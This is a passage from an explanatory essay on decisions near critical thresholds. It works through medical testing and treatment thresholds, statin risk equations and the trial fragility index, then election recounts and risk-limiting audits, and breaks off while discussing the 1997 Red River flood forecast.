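test-treatment threshold = ((1 − F)·C − T) / ((1 − F)·C + (1 − S)·B).

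Suppose a patient with chest pain has a 30 percent chance of coronary artery disease. The primer gives the exercise test a sensitivity of 70 percent and a false-positive rate of 15 percent. Suppose also that treatment adds 8 healthy weeks of life for a patient with the disease and takes away 2 for a patient without it, and that taking the test is as bad as losing 0.1 healthy weeks. The treatment threshold is 2/(2 + 8), or 20 percent. The testing threshold is 0.4/5.9, or 7 percent, and the test-treatment threshold is 1.6/4.1, or 39 percent. The patient should take the test because 30 percent is between the testing and test-treatment thresholds.

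| Policy for this patient | Average gain over no treatment |
|---|---|
| Do not treat | 0 weeks |
| Treat without testing | 1.0 weeks |
| Test, and treat if positive | 1.4 weeks |

A positive result raises the probability of disease to 67 percent, and a negative one lowers it to 13 percent, which is below the treatment threshold. The test is useful because its two possible results lead to different decisions. For a patient with typical angina, who has a 90 percent chance of the disease, a positive result raises the probability to 98 percent and a negative one lowers it only to 76 percent. Most physicians would still treat at 76 percent, so for them the test has no diagnostic value.

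These thresholds depend on the accuracy of the test, which is also an estimate. The primer lists 13 studies of CT scans for detecting the spread of lung cancer within the chest. Their estimates ranged from 29 to 95 percent for sensitivity and from 2 to 54 percent for the false-positive rate. If the chance of spread is 50 percent before the scan, a positive result raises it to 97 percent using one study's figures but only to 63 percent using another's. A doctor who relied on the wrong study could put a patient in the wrong zone even if the arithmetic was correct.

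The formulas also assume that every result is either positive or negative. But many tests give a reading on a scale, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) shows that a fixed cut-off makes the range in which testing seems worthwhile too narrow.

Suppose the chest-pain patient had a 42 percent chance of disease instead. At the usual cut-off, a negative exercise test would leave a probability of 20.4 percent, just above the treatment threshold, so the doctor would treat without testing. Suppose the doctor then counts only clearly normal readings as negative, and the test now detects 85 percent of patients with the disease and wrongly flags 40 percent of those without it. A negative result would leave a probability of 15 percent, and the patient could avoid treatment. This change raises the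 test-treatment threshold from 39 to 46 percent. Counting only clearly abnormal readings as positive can similarly lower the testing threshold.

For this patient, the better use of the test adds only about 0.1 weeks because the probability is near the edge of the testing range. Mungan's argument is about the best use of a test. It doesn't show that doctors order too few tests overall, since they may have other reasons for ordering too many.

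### Toss-ups and the patient's preferences

Near the treatment threshold, treating and not treating have almost the same expected value. In the chest-pain example, the gain from treating is 10 weeks multiplied by the probability of disease minus the threshold. A cardiologist who puts the chance of disease at 22 percent will recommend treatment, and a colleague who puts it at 18 percent will advise against it. Yet each believes the other's advice would leave the patient worse off by only 0.2 weeks, or about a day and a half.

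In their 1981 article *The Toss-up*, Kassirer and Pauker used this idea to explain disagreements between experts. When the options are nearly equal in value, two experts who read the evidence slightly differently can make opposite recommendations without either making a serious mistake. The explanation doesn't fit disputes that arise from poor evidence, where one option may be much better than the other.

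A choice between treating and not treating may also stop being a toss-up once a test is available. At a 20 percent chance of disease, treating the chest-pain patient at once and not treating have the same expected value, but testing first is better than either by about 0.8 weeks. The value of information from this test is highest at that point. The doctor should therefore check for a worthwhile test before calling the decision a toss-up.

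The patient's preferences belong in every such calculation, because B and C measure outcomes that the patient will live with. The doctor can treat the preference as an input and calculate its break-even value. If reasonable preferences lie on both sides of that value and no worthwhile test remains, the patient's preferences should settle the decision.

The primer describes a man with chronic pancreatitis, a painful inflammation of the pancreas, whose internists favoured surgery while his surgeons did not. The operation had a 5 percent death rate and relieved the pain of about 60 percent of patients. He expected to live 20 years and said that 20 years in pain were worth 12 years without it. In the primer's calculation, surgery was worth 16.8 healthy years and continued medical treatment was worth 12, and the surgeons agreed to operate. The figure for surgery leaves out deaths from the operation,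 and including them lowers it to 16.0.

Surgery was better unless the man valued 20 years in pain at more than the break-even value of 18.4 pain-free years. He answered 12, so the decision was clear. A patient with milder pain who answered 18 would face a toss-up, with 18.2 healthy years from surgery and 18 without it. That patient could reasonably refuse surgery just because they disliked the risk of dying on the operating table.

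### How much a patient's estimated risk can vary

The calculations so far took the patient's probability as given. In practice, it often comes from a prediction model, an equation or program that researchers fit to the records of earlier patients. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) examines how much a person's estimated risk would differ if the researchers had used a different sample of patients from the same population.

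They first simulated a population in which they knew everyone's true risk. They drew 1,000 samples of 100 people, fitted a model to each sample, and applied all the models to the same person, whose true risk was about 50 percent. The estimates ranged from 14 to 85 percent. With samples of 5,000 people, the estimates for someone at this risk still varied by about 10 percentage points around the truth.

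Researchers with real data don't know the true risks, so Riley and Collins recommend *bootstrapping*. The researchers draw patients at random from their own data, allowing repeats, until they have a sample of the original size. They then rebuild the model from scratch, use it to predict the risk of every original patient, and repeat the process at least 200 times. The spread of the predictions for a patient shows how much that patient's estimated risk depends on who happened to be in the data.

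Riley and Collins measured how much patients' predicted risk of death changed when they refitted a model, using records of 40,830 heart attack patients, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. With all the records, the average change was only 0.3 percentage points. With a random 300 of the patients, the average change was 3 points, and for a patient whose original predicted risk was 50 percent, the refitted models' predictions ranged from 10 to 80 percent. Even with 752 patients, the minimum under their own sample-size formula, predictions ranged from about 20 to 60 percent for patients whose original predicted risk was 40 percent.

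The average changes look small because most of these patients were at low risk. A model can therefore seem stable overall but be unreliable for the patients whose treatment is in doubt. Different kinds of model can also perform equally well on average but disagree about individual patients, as *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* illustrates for blood clots in the leg.

Riley and Collins propose measuring the instability of decisions with a *classification instability index*, the share of refitted models that put a patient on the other side of the treatment threshold from the original model. It resembles the flip probability but covers only the error from limited data. A high index is normal near the threshold but more worrying far from it, where it can occur if the model was built on few patients. Large swings in a very high predicted risk may not matter if the threshold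 is low.

*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives a case in which allowing for this uncertainty reverses the decision. A man wants a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is at least 5 percent. The fitted equation gives 5.1 percent, but the average of his bootstrap distribution is 4.7 percent because the distribution is lopsided. Having the biopsy and skipping it differ very little in expected value, so this is a toss-up by Kassirer and Pauker's standard. If he must decide now, he should use the average, which favors no biopsy. Riley and colleagues suggest that a 60–40 split across the threshold might justify gathering more information first.

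### Statins and the change of risk equations

Bootstrapping can't detect when a method overestimates or underestimates everyone's risk. In the United States, a dispute about this kind of error has affected treatment advice for millions of people. For about a decade, doctors used the *pooled cohort equations* to estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within 10 years, and the main threshold for recommending a cholesterol-lowering statin was 7.5 percent. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found these equations overestimate current risk by 40 to 80 percent.

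In 2023 the American Heart Association published replacements, the PREVENT equations, which are based on more than 3 million adults and give much lower risk estimates. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) applied both sets of equations to a national health survey and found a median 10-year risk of 6.0 percent with the old equations and 2.5 percent with the new. Earlier analyses had projected that 14 to 17 million adults would lose their statin recommendation under the new equations if the thresholds stayed the same. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* reports that the switch reduced eligibility by 78 percent among 36,430 primary care patients in Tennessee who were not taking statins.

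The current US guideline, from March 2026, adopted PREVENT and lowered the thresholds. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, summarise its rules for adults aged 30 to 79 who have no known cardiovascular disease and whose LDL ("bad") cholesterol is between 70 and 189 mg/dL:

| 10-year risk | Advice on statins |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Mainly lifestyle advice. At ages 30–59, a statin is reasonable if LDL is at least 160 or 30-year risk is at least 10% |
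| 3% to below 5% | Consider a statin after discussing it with the patient and looking at other risk factors |
| 5% to below 10% | Start a statin of at least moderate intensity |
| 10% or more | Start a high-intensity statin |

Diao and colleagues separated the effects of the new equations and the lower threshold. For the guideline's firmest recommendations, the equations alone removed 10.4 million adults and the lower threshold restored 7.4 million, a net loss of 3.0 million. Black adults had the largest loss of any racial or ethnic group, about 4 percentage points compared with 1.6 for all adults. But when the researchers also counted people for whom a statin is merely reasonable, the total rose by 20.8 million, mainly because of the new 30-year rule.

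Spitz and colleagues also estimated the wider expansion, at 11.2 million adults, and the ACC's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) describes a study that put it at nearly 25 million. The three studies cover different groups of adults, and their estimates are closer for the share who gain eligibility, at 12 to 15 percentage points.

*AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (Guideline Central, 2026) gives two reasons for the lower thresholds. First, in trials the benefits of statins exceeded the harms for people with a 10-year risk of 3 percent or more. The treatment-threshold formula is based on the same comparison of benefits and harms. Second, a PREVENT threshold of 3 percent selects about as many people as a 5 percent threshold did with the old equations. This keeps the number of patients steady but doesn't show that either threshold was right.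 With new estimates 40 to 50 percent lower, the old 7.5 percent threshold would be equivalent to about 4 percent. The guideline's threshold is 5 percent, which helps explain why its strongest recommendations cover fewer people.

It is also unclear which equations are more accurate for this decision. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* compared predictions with outcomes in a large group of US patients. The old equations overestimated risk in the group as a whole. But among patients who never took statins, they came close except at the highest risks, while PREVENT predicted too few heart attacks and strokes. Someone deciding whether to start a statin needs to know the risk without one. Patients who take statins have fewer heart attacks, so equations fitted to a population that includes many of them may understate the risk without a statin.

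The guideline reduces the effect of such errors on a single patient near 5 percent, because a fall from 5.1 to 4.9 percent only changes the advice from starting a statin to considering one. If the decision is still uncertain, the guideline suggests a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries, which serves as the test in Pauker and Kassirer's middle zone.

### Trial results that depend on a few patients

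Doctors estimate benefit and harm largely from clinical trials, and a trial's result can also fall close to a threshold. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its *p-value* is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment has no effect.

Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*, proposed a *fragility index* to measure how easily a significant result loses its significance. It applies to trials with two equal groups and a yes-or-no outcome. The analyst takes the group with fewer events, such as heart attacks, and changes one patient at a time from "no event" to "event", recalculating the p-value after each change with Fisher's exact test, a standard method for two-by-two tables. The index is the number of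 changes needed to bring the p-value to 0.05 or above.

In their example, 100 patients take a drug and 100 take a placebo:

| | Heart attack | No heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Drug, as observed | 1 | 99 |
| Drug, after one change | 2 | 98 |
| Placebo | 9 | 91 |

The observed p-value is 0.02. Changing one patient's outcome raises it to 0.06, so the fragility index is 1. The estimated effect is still large, since the drug's apparent reduction in heart attacks only falls from 89 to 78 percent. But the result is no longer "significant", so a doctor who recommends the drug only when the result is significant would reverse their advice because of a small change in the evidence.

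Walsh and colleagues compare this with a trial that has 4,000 patients in each group, with 200 heart attacks in one group and 250 in the other. The p-value is again 0.02, but it takes nine extra heart attacks for the result to lose significance. The larger trial can therefore withstand more mistakes, but not clearly a higher rate of them, because nine is 0.2 percent of its treated patients, compared with 1 percent in the small trial.

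Walsh and colleagues then calculated the fragility index for 399 trials with significant results from five leading medical journals. The median was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. In 40 trials the index was 0, because the result was no longer significant when they used Fisher's test instead of the original analysis. Of the 306 trials that clearly reported how many patients they had lost track of, 53 percent had lost more patients than their fragility index. When they counted only losses from the group with fewer events, the figure was 43 percent.

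This comparison shows that the missing patients could have changed the verdict, not that they probably would have. They would have changed it only if they had many more events in one group than in the other. The comparison is most worrying when patients may have dropped out because of how the treatment affected them.

The LIMIT-2 trial tested intravenous magnesium in 2,316 patients with suspected heart attacks. Deaths fell by 24 percent with a p-value of 0.04. The fragility index was 1, meaning that a different outcome for one patient would have made the result statistically nonsignificant. Three years later, a trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit. The p-value was already a reason for caution, so this case doesn't show that the fragility index would have added anything.

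The main objection to the fragility index is that it rises as the p-value falls and as the sample grows, even when the true effect stays the same. *The weakness of fragility index exposed* reports that simulations by Carter and colleagues showed this. Data from Walsh and colleagues fit the pattern, with a median index of 3 for trials with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 and 26 for those below 0.001. In 66 trials on premature babies, *The Fragility Index of Randomized Controlled Trials for Preterm Neonates* found a correlation of −0.86 between the index and the p-value.

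*The fragility index* found that the correlation was only −0.37 in 123 head and neck cancer trials. But that figure measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so it can understate a strong curved relationship. Gelman (2017) makes a more basic criticism in *Fragility index is too fragile*. He agrees with a correspondent that researchers should stop relying on significance instead of looking for ways to strengthen it.

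Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026) defend the index in *Fragility measures for typical cases*, while accepting that it is closely linked to the p-value. They argue that requiring an index above some minimum amounts to a stricter significance test, which produces fewer false positives. Unlike the p-value, the index also expresses the result as a number of patients, which doctors can compare with the number whose outcomes are missing or doubtful.

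They do see a different weakness in the index, which may depend on very unusual patients. In their example, 20 of 400 treated patients and 15 of 400 untreated patients have an event, a difference that is not significant. Changing seven patients' outcomes would make it significant, but all seven must be among the 15 untreated patients who had an event, or 2 percent of the trial. Their alternative is the smallest group size at which more than half of all possible groups contain patients whose changed outcomes would change whether the result is significant.

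## Elections: checking a count when the margin is small

A patient near a treatment threshold usually loses little from the wrong decision. But in an election, a single ballot can change who governs, because a candidate who leads by one vote takes the whole office, just like one who leads by a million. On election day in November 2026, Vivian Marie Hall was three votes short of winning a seat in New Hampshire's House of Representatives. After a recount, she won it by one vote, as Wisniewski reported in *After a recount, NH House seat decided by a single vote* (2026).

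The estimate here is the reported lead, and the threshold is a lead of zero. The error comes from misread, misplaced or miscounted ballots.

### How often recounts change the winner

FairVote, a US group that campaigns for electoral reform, tracks recounts in statewide general elections. Its study of 2000 to 2019 covered 5,778 elections, of which 31 went to a full recount and three changed winner. The average recount moved the lead by 430 votes, or 0.024 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Noteworthy recounts in the United States*. The newest edition, Otis and Williams (2026), in *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2025*, has 7,437 elections and 37 recounts, with an average shift of 0.03 percent. It adds no reversals to the original three:

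| Election | First count | After the recount | Shift in votes | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington governor, 2004 | Rossi by 261 | Gregoire by 129 | 390 | 0.01 |
| Vermont auditor, 2006 | Brock by 137 | Salmon by 102 | 239 | 0.11 |
| Minnesota US senator, 2008 | Coleman by 215 | Franken by 225 | 440 | 0.02 |

Three reversals in 37 recounts is 8 percent, but the rate was higher when the margin was very small. In FairVote's *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2023*, 15 of 36 recounts began with a lead of less than 0.1 percent. All three reversals were among those 15, a rate of one in five.

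Recounts usually raise both candidates' totals, because people can read marks that a machine rejects. On average, winners gained 0.08 percentage points and runners-up gained 0.07. Most of the error in a first count therefore affects both sides equally and does not change the lead.

After the November 2026 congressional election in southern Minnesota, officials counted more than 325,000 ballots by hand, and Jake Johnson's lead went from 324 votes to 317 (MPR News, *Jake Johnson gives Democrats 260th U.S. House seat*, 2026). The campaigns challenged 152 ballots, which a state board had yet to review in early December. Even if every challenge moved the lead by two votes, the total change would be 304 votes, less than Johnson's lead. In North Carolina, a recount of another close congressional race that month confirmed Chuck Hubbard's 330-vote lead over Virginia Foxx (McMorris, *Virginia Foxx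 Concedes to Chuck Hubbard After Recount*, 2026).

Random counting errors tend to shift the lead by a larger share of the vote in a small electorate. Suppose counters misread one ballot in 1,000, and each mistake moves the lead by one vote in a random direction. Among 3,000 ballots, the error in the lead has a standard deviation of 1.7 votes, or 0.06 percent of the total. Among 3 million ballots, it is 55 votes, or 0.002 percent. A lead of 0.05 percent would then be very safe in a large state but uncertain in a small town. Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026) relays a Boston Globe report that four incoming members of the New Hampshire House won by one vote.

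Real errors are also less independent than in this calculation. Most of Vermont's shift came from places that had recorded their hand counts wrongly on election night. One clerical mistake can move dozens of votes in the same direction, so a bell curve based on misread ballots understates the chance of a large shift.

### Florida in 2000

In the 2000 presidential election, both George W. Bush and Al Gore needed Florida's 25 electoral votes to win. The first count put Bush ahead by 1,784 votes out of nearly 6 million. That was close enough for an automatic machine recount, which cut his lead to about 300. Late overseas ballots and partial hand recounts changed it again, and the state certified a lead of 537 votes, or 0.009 percent.

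Many counties used punch cards. A voter pushed a stylus through the card to knock out a small rectangle, called a chad, and a machine counted the holes. Sometimes the chad kept hanging by a corner, or the stylus only dented it. The machine then often detected no vote for president, which officials call an *undervote*. If it detected votes for two or more candidates, which is called an *overvote*, it rejected the vote as well.

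The layout of the ballot caused other mistakes. Palm Beach County printed the candidates on two facing pages with a single column of holes between them. Gore was second on the left-hand page, but the second hole belonged to Pat Buchanan, the first candidate on the right. *The Butterfly Did It* (Wand, Shotts and colleagues, 2001) estimated that this "butterfly ballot" led more than 2,000 Democratic voters to choose Buchanan by mistake. Part of the evidence was that Buchanan's share was about four times as high on the butterfly ballot as among the county's absentee voters, whose ballots had a different layout. No recount could recover those votes, because the cards were clearly punched for Buchanan.

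Gore asked for hand recounts in four counties. Florida law required counters to look for the voter's intent but did not specify which marks were enough to show it. Counties applied different standards to the same kind of dent, and Palm Beach changed its standard during the count. On December 8, Florida's Supreme Court ordered a hand count of undervotes across the state. The US Supreme Court halted it the next day. On December 12 it ruled that counting without a uniform standard violated the constitutional right to equal protection. It also held, five to four, that there was no time left to fix the problem, and Bush became president.

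Eight news organisations then paid NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, to examine 175,010 ballots that the machines had rejected. NORC's staff recorded the marks on each one, so that the newspapers could work out who would have won under different rules. They published the results in November 2001:

| Ballots included and standard used | Winner |
|---|---|
| All rejected ballots, each county's own standard | Gore by 171 |
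| All rejected ballots, only clean punches and properly filled ovals | Gore by 115 |
| All rejected ballots, any dent or mark | Gore by 107 |
| All rejected ballots, at least one corner detached or any mark on a scanned ballot | Gore by 60 |
| Hand recounts in the four counties Gore chose | Bush by 225 |
| Undervotes statewide, at least one corner detached or any mark on a scanned ballot | Bush by 430 |
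| The court-ordered recount as counties planned to carry it out | Bush by 493 |

The winner depended mainly on whether the overvotes counted. On some of these ballots the voter's choice was obvious, such as when a voter filled in the oval for Gore and also wrote "Gore" in the space for other candidates. The machine registered two votes, although a person could see that both were for Gore. Yet neither side had asked the courts for a statewide hand count that included overvotes.

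The standard for a valid mark could also decide the winner when only undervotes were reviewed. In a separate review for the *Miami Herald* and *USA Today*, Bush won by 1,665 votes if every dent counted, as Gore's lawyers had argued it should, and Gore won by 3 if only clean punches counted.

### Counting errors and unsettled definitions

A recount reduces counting error. If a machine skips a stack of ballots or a clerk writes 97 as 79, a careful second count will probably catch the mistake. Further counts under the same rule should produce nearly the same total.

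Repeating a count doesn't help if the definition of a vote is unsettled. Counters who accept dents in a punch card as votes will reach a different total from counters who require clean holes, and more care will only make each group surer of its own number. Someone has to choose the rule, and after the first count everybody knows which candidate each rule would help. In 2002 Congress therefore required every state to adopt a uniform definition of a vote for each type of voting system it uses.

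Even a uniform definition leaves some ballots to judgement. In November 2026, the mayor of Spring Lake Park, Minnesota, Robert Nelson, and his challenger, Halyn Roth, received 1,401 votes each. During the recount, Roth challenged a ballot with a clear pen mark in Nelson's oval and a small dot in Roth's. The city administrator, who had 25 years of experience with Minnesota elections, thought the voter's intent was clear and recommended counting the ballot for Nelson. The city council, acting as the canvassing board, voted 3 to 1 to reject it, and Roth won by one vote. One of the three members who voted to reject the ballot told reporters that the mark for Nelson was less distinct than the voter's marks in other races, according to MPR News' *Spring Lake Park Mayor decision could be taken to court* (2026).

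A judge dismissed Nelson's lawsuit because Nelson had missed a mailing deadline (Keller and Wermus, *Spring Lake Park mayor race*, 2026), so the court never ruled on whether the ballot was valid. Nobody had miscounted the ballot, and after another recount the council would still have had to interpret the same dot.

### Risk-limiting audits

Recounting every ballot is expensive, and most elections aren't close enough to need it. A *risk-limiting audit* checks a random sample of paper ballots and keeps enlarging it until there is strong evidence for the reported winner, or until people have counted every ballot by hand. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-limiting Audits*, describe the main methods. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. The steps are as follows:

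1. Officials secure the paper ballots and list how many are in each container, so that they can give every ballot the same chance of selection.
2. They fix the risk limit, for example at 5 percent, and start a random number generator from a public roll of dice.
3. They draw ballots at random, and people read the votes on them.
4. They calculate how strongly the sample supports the reported winner. If the evidence is strong enough for the risk limit, the audit stops and the result stands.
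5. Otherwise they draw more ballots. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count everything by hand, and that count decides the winner.

The simplest method is *ballot polling*, which uses only the votes on the sampled ballots. Suppose the machines report that A beat B by 55 percent to 45, a margin of 10 percent. The auditor starts with a score of 1. Each sampled ballot for A multiplies the score by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, and each ballot for B multiplies it by 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. The audit stops if the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit of 5 percent.

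If the election was really a tie, gains and losses are equally likely and the average score stays at 1. Because the score also can't go below zero, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If B really won, the chance is lower. If the reported result is right, the score grows by about 0.5 percent per ballot and reaches 20 after about 600 ballots on average.

*Ballot comparison* needs a machine that records how it read each ballot. Auditors draw a ballot and compare it with its record. A single misreading can exaggerate the winner's lead by at most two votes, by giving the winner a vote that belongs to the loser. A false lead of 10 percent therefore means that the machine misread at least 5 percent of the ballots. In that case, the chance of drawing 59 ballots and finding no mistake is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent, so 59 matching ballots are enough.

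For a margin m and a risk limit α, the approximate sample sizes are

ballot polling: 2·ln(1/α) / m²

ballot comparison, if the sample contains no errors: 2·ln(1/α) / m.

At a risk limit of 5 percent, 2·ln(1/α) is about 6, which gives these figures:

| Margin | Ballot polling | Ballot comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 60 |
| 1% | 60,000 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 6 million | 6,000 |

When the margin shrinks tenfold, a polling audit needs a sample 100 times larger, because the random error in a sample shrinks only with the square root of its size. A comparison audit needs a sample only ten times larger, because the auditor is looking for mistakes, not re-estimating the vote. For comparison audits, the margin m is the lead in votes divided by the total number of ballots, including those with no valid vote in the race.

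Lindeman and Stark use a slightly larger comparison sample so that a few errors do not force a full count. At a risk limit of 10 percent and a margin of m, their rule requires 4.8/m ballots if there are no errors. Each error that exaggerated the lead by one vote adds 1.4/m ballots, and each two-vote error adds about 7/m. With a margin of 1 percent, the sample starts at 480 ballots and grows by 140 for each one-vote error and about 700 for each two-vote error.

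The sample size hardly depends on the number of voters until the sample becomes a large part of the total. In Johnson's congressional race, where the margin was about 0.1 percent, a comparison audit that found no errors would have needed some 6,000 ballots instead of 325,000. Ballot polling would have needed more ballots than voters cast, so officials would have had to count them all. In Georgia in 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by about a quarter of a percentage point, and ballot polling would have needed nearly a million ballots. NCSL's *Recounts Provide Reassurance, Rarely Reversal* mentions that Georgia instead counted every ballot in the state as part of its risk-limiting audit.

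A risk limit of 5 percent is the maximum chance that an audit will fail to correct a wrong result, not the chance that the announced winner is wrong. If one machine count in 100 names the wrong winner, an audit with this limit leaves at most one wrong result in 2,000 elections on average. This guarantee holds only if officials have kept the paper ballots safe. The right winner here means the one a full hand count would find, so the guarantee also depends on the rule for reading ballots.

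Florida's margin in the 2000 presidential election was 0.009 percent. For a margin that small, a comparison audit needs to check about 67,000 ballots if it finds no errors. But the machines had rejected nearly 3 percent of Florida's ballots, so the sample would have contained about 1,900 rejected ballots. Auditors would probably have found enough discrepancies to require a full hand count, and then they would have had to decide what counted as a vote.

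### When to recount

States differ widely on which results they recount. By Otis and Williams's count, 27 states and Washington, D.C. recount automatically when a result is very close, but seven of those do so only for an exact tie. Candidates or voters can request a recount in 41 states and D.C., according to Greene (2026), in *How Do Election Recounts Work*. Some of the rules are:

| Place | Rule |
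|---|---|
| Arizona | Automatic within 0.5%, raised from 0.1% |
| Hawaii | Automatic within 0.25% |
| California | No automatic recounts |
| Minnesota, US House | Public funding if the loser asks and the margin is small enough |
| Mississippi | No provision for recounts in close races |

The California entry comes from Hernández (2026), *Several local races are still too close to call*. In Pennsylvania, voters petitioned for a recount of a state House race in which the leading candidate was ahead by 28 votes. Walker (2026), in *Razor-close Pennsylvania state House election may be heading to a recount*, noted that this might be the state's first full recount of a legislative race in decades.

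A recount can improve the choice of winner only if it might change it. A trigger of 0.5 percent is about 17 times the average shift in FairVote's data, and no recount has reversed a lead that large since at least 2002, according to ABC News' *Don't count on a recount to change the winner in close elections*. FairVote recommends automatic recounts within 0.1 percent, which would cover all three reversals. But Vermont's recount moved the lead by 0.11 percentage points, enough to overturn a result just outside that limit. In small districts, random errors are a larger share of the vote, so it would be useful to add a minimum number of votes to the percentage.

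Many states also let losing candidates pay for a recount at any margin. Tina Peters paid $256,000 for one after losing a Colorado primary by 14 percentage points, and gained 13 votes. FairVote used to recommend allowing requested recounts at margins of up to 5 percent, and Otis and Williams now recommend 1 percent. FairVote argues that hopeless recounts weaken trust in elections, but it offers no measurements of this, and a recount that confirms the result can also reassure people.

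Any fixed trigger for a recount creates a new knife-edge. If the trigger is 0.5 percent, a lead of 0.49 percent brings a full recount, while a lead of 0.51 percent may bring no check. A risk-limiting audit avoids this jump because the number of ballots checked rises gradually as the margin shrinks.

### Breaking ties by lot

When two candidates tie, 35 states use some form of drawing lots and 14 hold a new election, according to a 2014 count cited in *Mayoral race could be decided by which name is drawn from bag* (Sanders, 2026). Drawing lots is quick and cheap, and neither candidate can influence a fair draw. A new election lets voters choose again, but it costs more and different people may turn out.

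In 2017, a successful challenge to one ballot turned a Virginia legislative race into a tie. Officials broke the tie by drawing a name from a bowl. They drew David Yancey's, which let the Republicans keep control of the state's House of Delegates.

A lottery is a reasonable way to settle a real tie, but a poor substitute for an accurate count. Spring Lake Park held its lottery before a recount. Nelson won the draw, but Roth then asked for a recount, which ended the tie. Recounting first would have spared the city from announcing a winner and then replacing him.

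### Close eliminations in ranked-choice elections

In an ordinary election, the lead over the runner-up shows how many ballots would have to change to reverse the result. A *ranked-choice* election can be much closer than its final lead suggests. Voters rank the candidates, and if nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest. Each of that candidate's ballots then goes to the voter's next choice, and the process repeats until a candidate has a majority.

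Suppose 1,000 voters rank Ana, Ben and Cara as follows:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Ana | Ben | Cara |
| 301 | Cara | Ben | Ana |
| 190 | Ben | Ana | Cara |
| 109 | Ben | Cara | Ana |

Ben has 299 first choices, two fewer than Cara, so he is eliminated first. Ana gains 190 of his ballots and Cara gains 109. Ana wins by 590 to 410, a lead of 18 percentage points.

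Now suppose the machines swapped the first and second choices on two ballots that ranked Ben first and Cara second. The correct first-choice totals are 301 for Ben and 299 for Cara, so Cara should have been eliminated first. All her ballots would then have gone to Ben, who would have beaten Ana by 600 to 400. Two errors in 1,000 ballots changed the winner, even though neither possible final round is close.

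A recount rule based only on the final lead would miss the two-vote gap between Ben and Cara. By the comparison formula, a lead of 18 percent needs an audit of about 33 ballots. The gap between Ben and Cara is only 0.2 percent, for which the formula gives 3,000 ballots. That is three times as many as exist, so officials would have to count every ballot.

A close elimination matters only if it could change the winner. If two minor candidates have 5 and 6 first choices and the same person wins whichever is eliminated first, eliminating the wrong one doesn't affect the result. An auditor therefore needs to find the smallest number of changed ballots that would produce a different winner, considering every possible order of elimination.

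## Forecasting: acting on a prediction near a critical level

A town that expects a flood has to build its defences from a forecast, because it can't measure the river's peak in advance the way an election official can recount a close vote. The threshold is the top of the levees, the embankments that hold the river back. A peak just below it may do little damage, but one just above it can flood thousands of homes.

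### The Red River flood of 1997

The Red River of the North runs between Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. In late February 1997, after a winter of heavy snow, the US National Weather Service forecast that the coming flood would peak at 47.5 feet on the local gauge if no more rain or snow fell, and at 49 feet with normal precipitation. The record, from 1979, was 48.8 feet.

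City officials added a 3-foot buffer to the higher figure and prepared for 52 feet, according to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003). FEMA's *1997 Grand Forks Flood By The Numbers* (2022) gives the same height for the levees. The river crested at 54.35 feet. The timetable of the National Weather Service shows how late the forecasts caught up:

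| Date in 1997 | River level (feet) | Forecast crest (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| April 13 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| April 14 | 43.7 | 50.0 |
| April 17, evening | 50.9 | 51.5–52.0 |
| April 18, morning | 52.0 | 53.0 |
| April 18, evening | 52.6 | 54.0 |
| April 22 | 54.35 (crest) | |

On April 16 the US Army Corps of Engineers alerted its crews to raise the levees to 54 feet. Two days later the levees began to fail at river levels between 51.6 and 53.0 feet. About 90 percent of Grand Forks' 52,500 residents evacuated. The National Weather Service's *Event Overview* reports no deaths directly from the flood and about $3.6 billion in damage in and around the two cities.

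The forecasters had predicted the river's flow fairly well. On April 16 they expected a peak of about 110,000 cubic feet per second and a crest of at most 50.5 feet. The flow at the crest was 114,000, but the water stood 3.8 feet higher than they expected. Forecasters convert flow into water level using a *rating curve* based on past measurements. There were no measurements above the 1979 record, so their software extended the curve automatically. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* attributes 2.0 feet of the error to the river's very gentle slope, 0.8 to bridges and 0.4 to the flow forecast, and leaves 0.6 unexplained.

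The Corps had a draft curve, which it had not shared with the forecasters, that gave 54 feet for a flow of 110,000. In hindsight it looks like the better curve, but it was also inaccurate during the flood. The National Weather Service's *Hydraulic Analysis in the Grand Forks Vicinity* shows that it gave 57 feet for the highest flow, four days before the crest, when the river stood at only 52. Before the flood, nobody had good grounds for trusting either curve at such levels. The forecasters could still have warned that their own curve went beyond the data.

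### A forecast that people read as a ceiling

Roger Pielke, who studies how policymakers use science, interviewed local decision-makers in May 1997 and published his analysis in *Who decides?* (1999). Extracts in *El Niño Policy Issues*, from Oceanography in the 21st Century, show that they had understood the outlook differently. Some expected a crest between 47.5 and 49 feet. Others took 49 feet as exact or as an upper limit, and the local newspaper wrote of a "maximum 49-foot crest". Those who allowed for error gave margins ranging from 1 to 6 feet.

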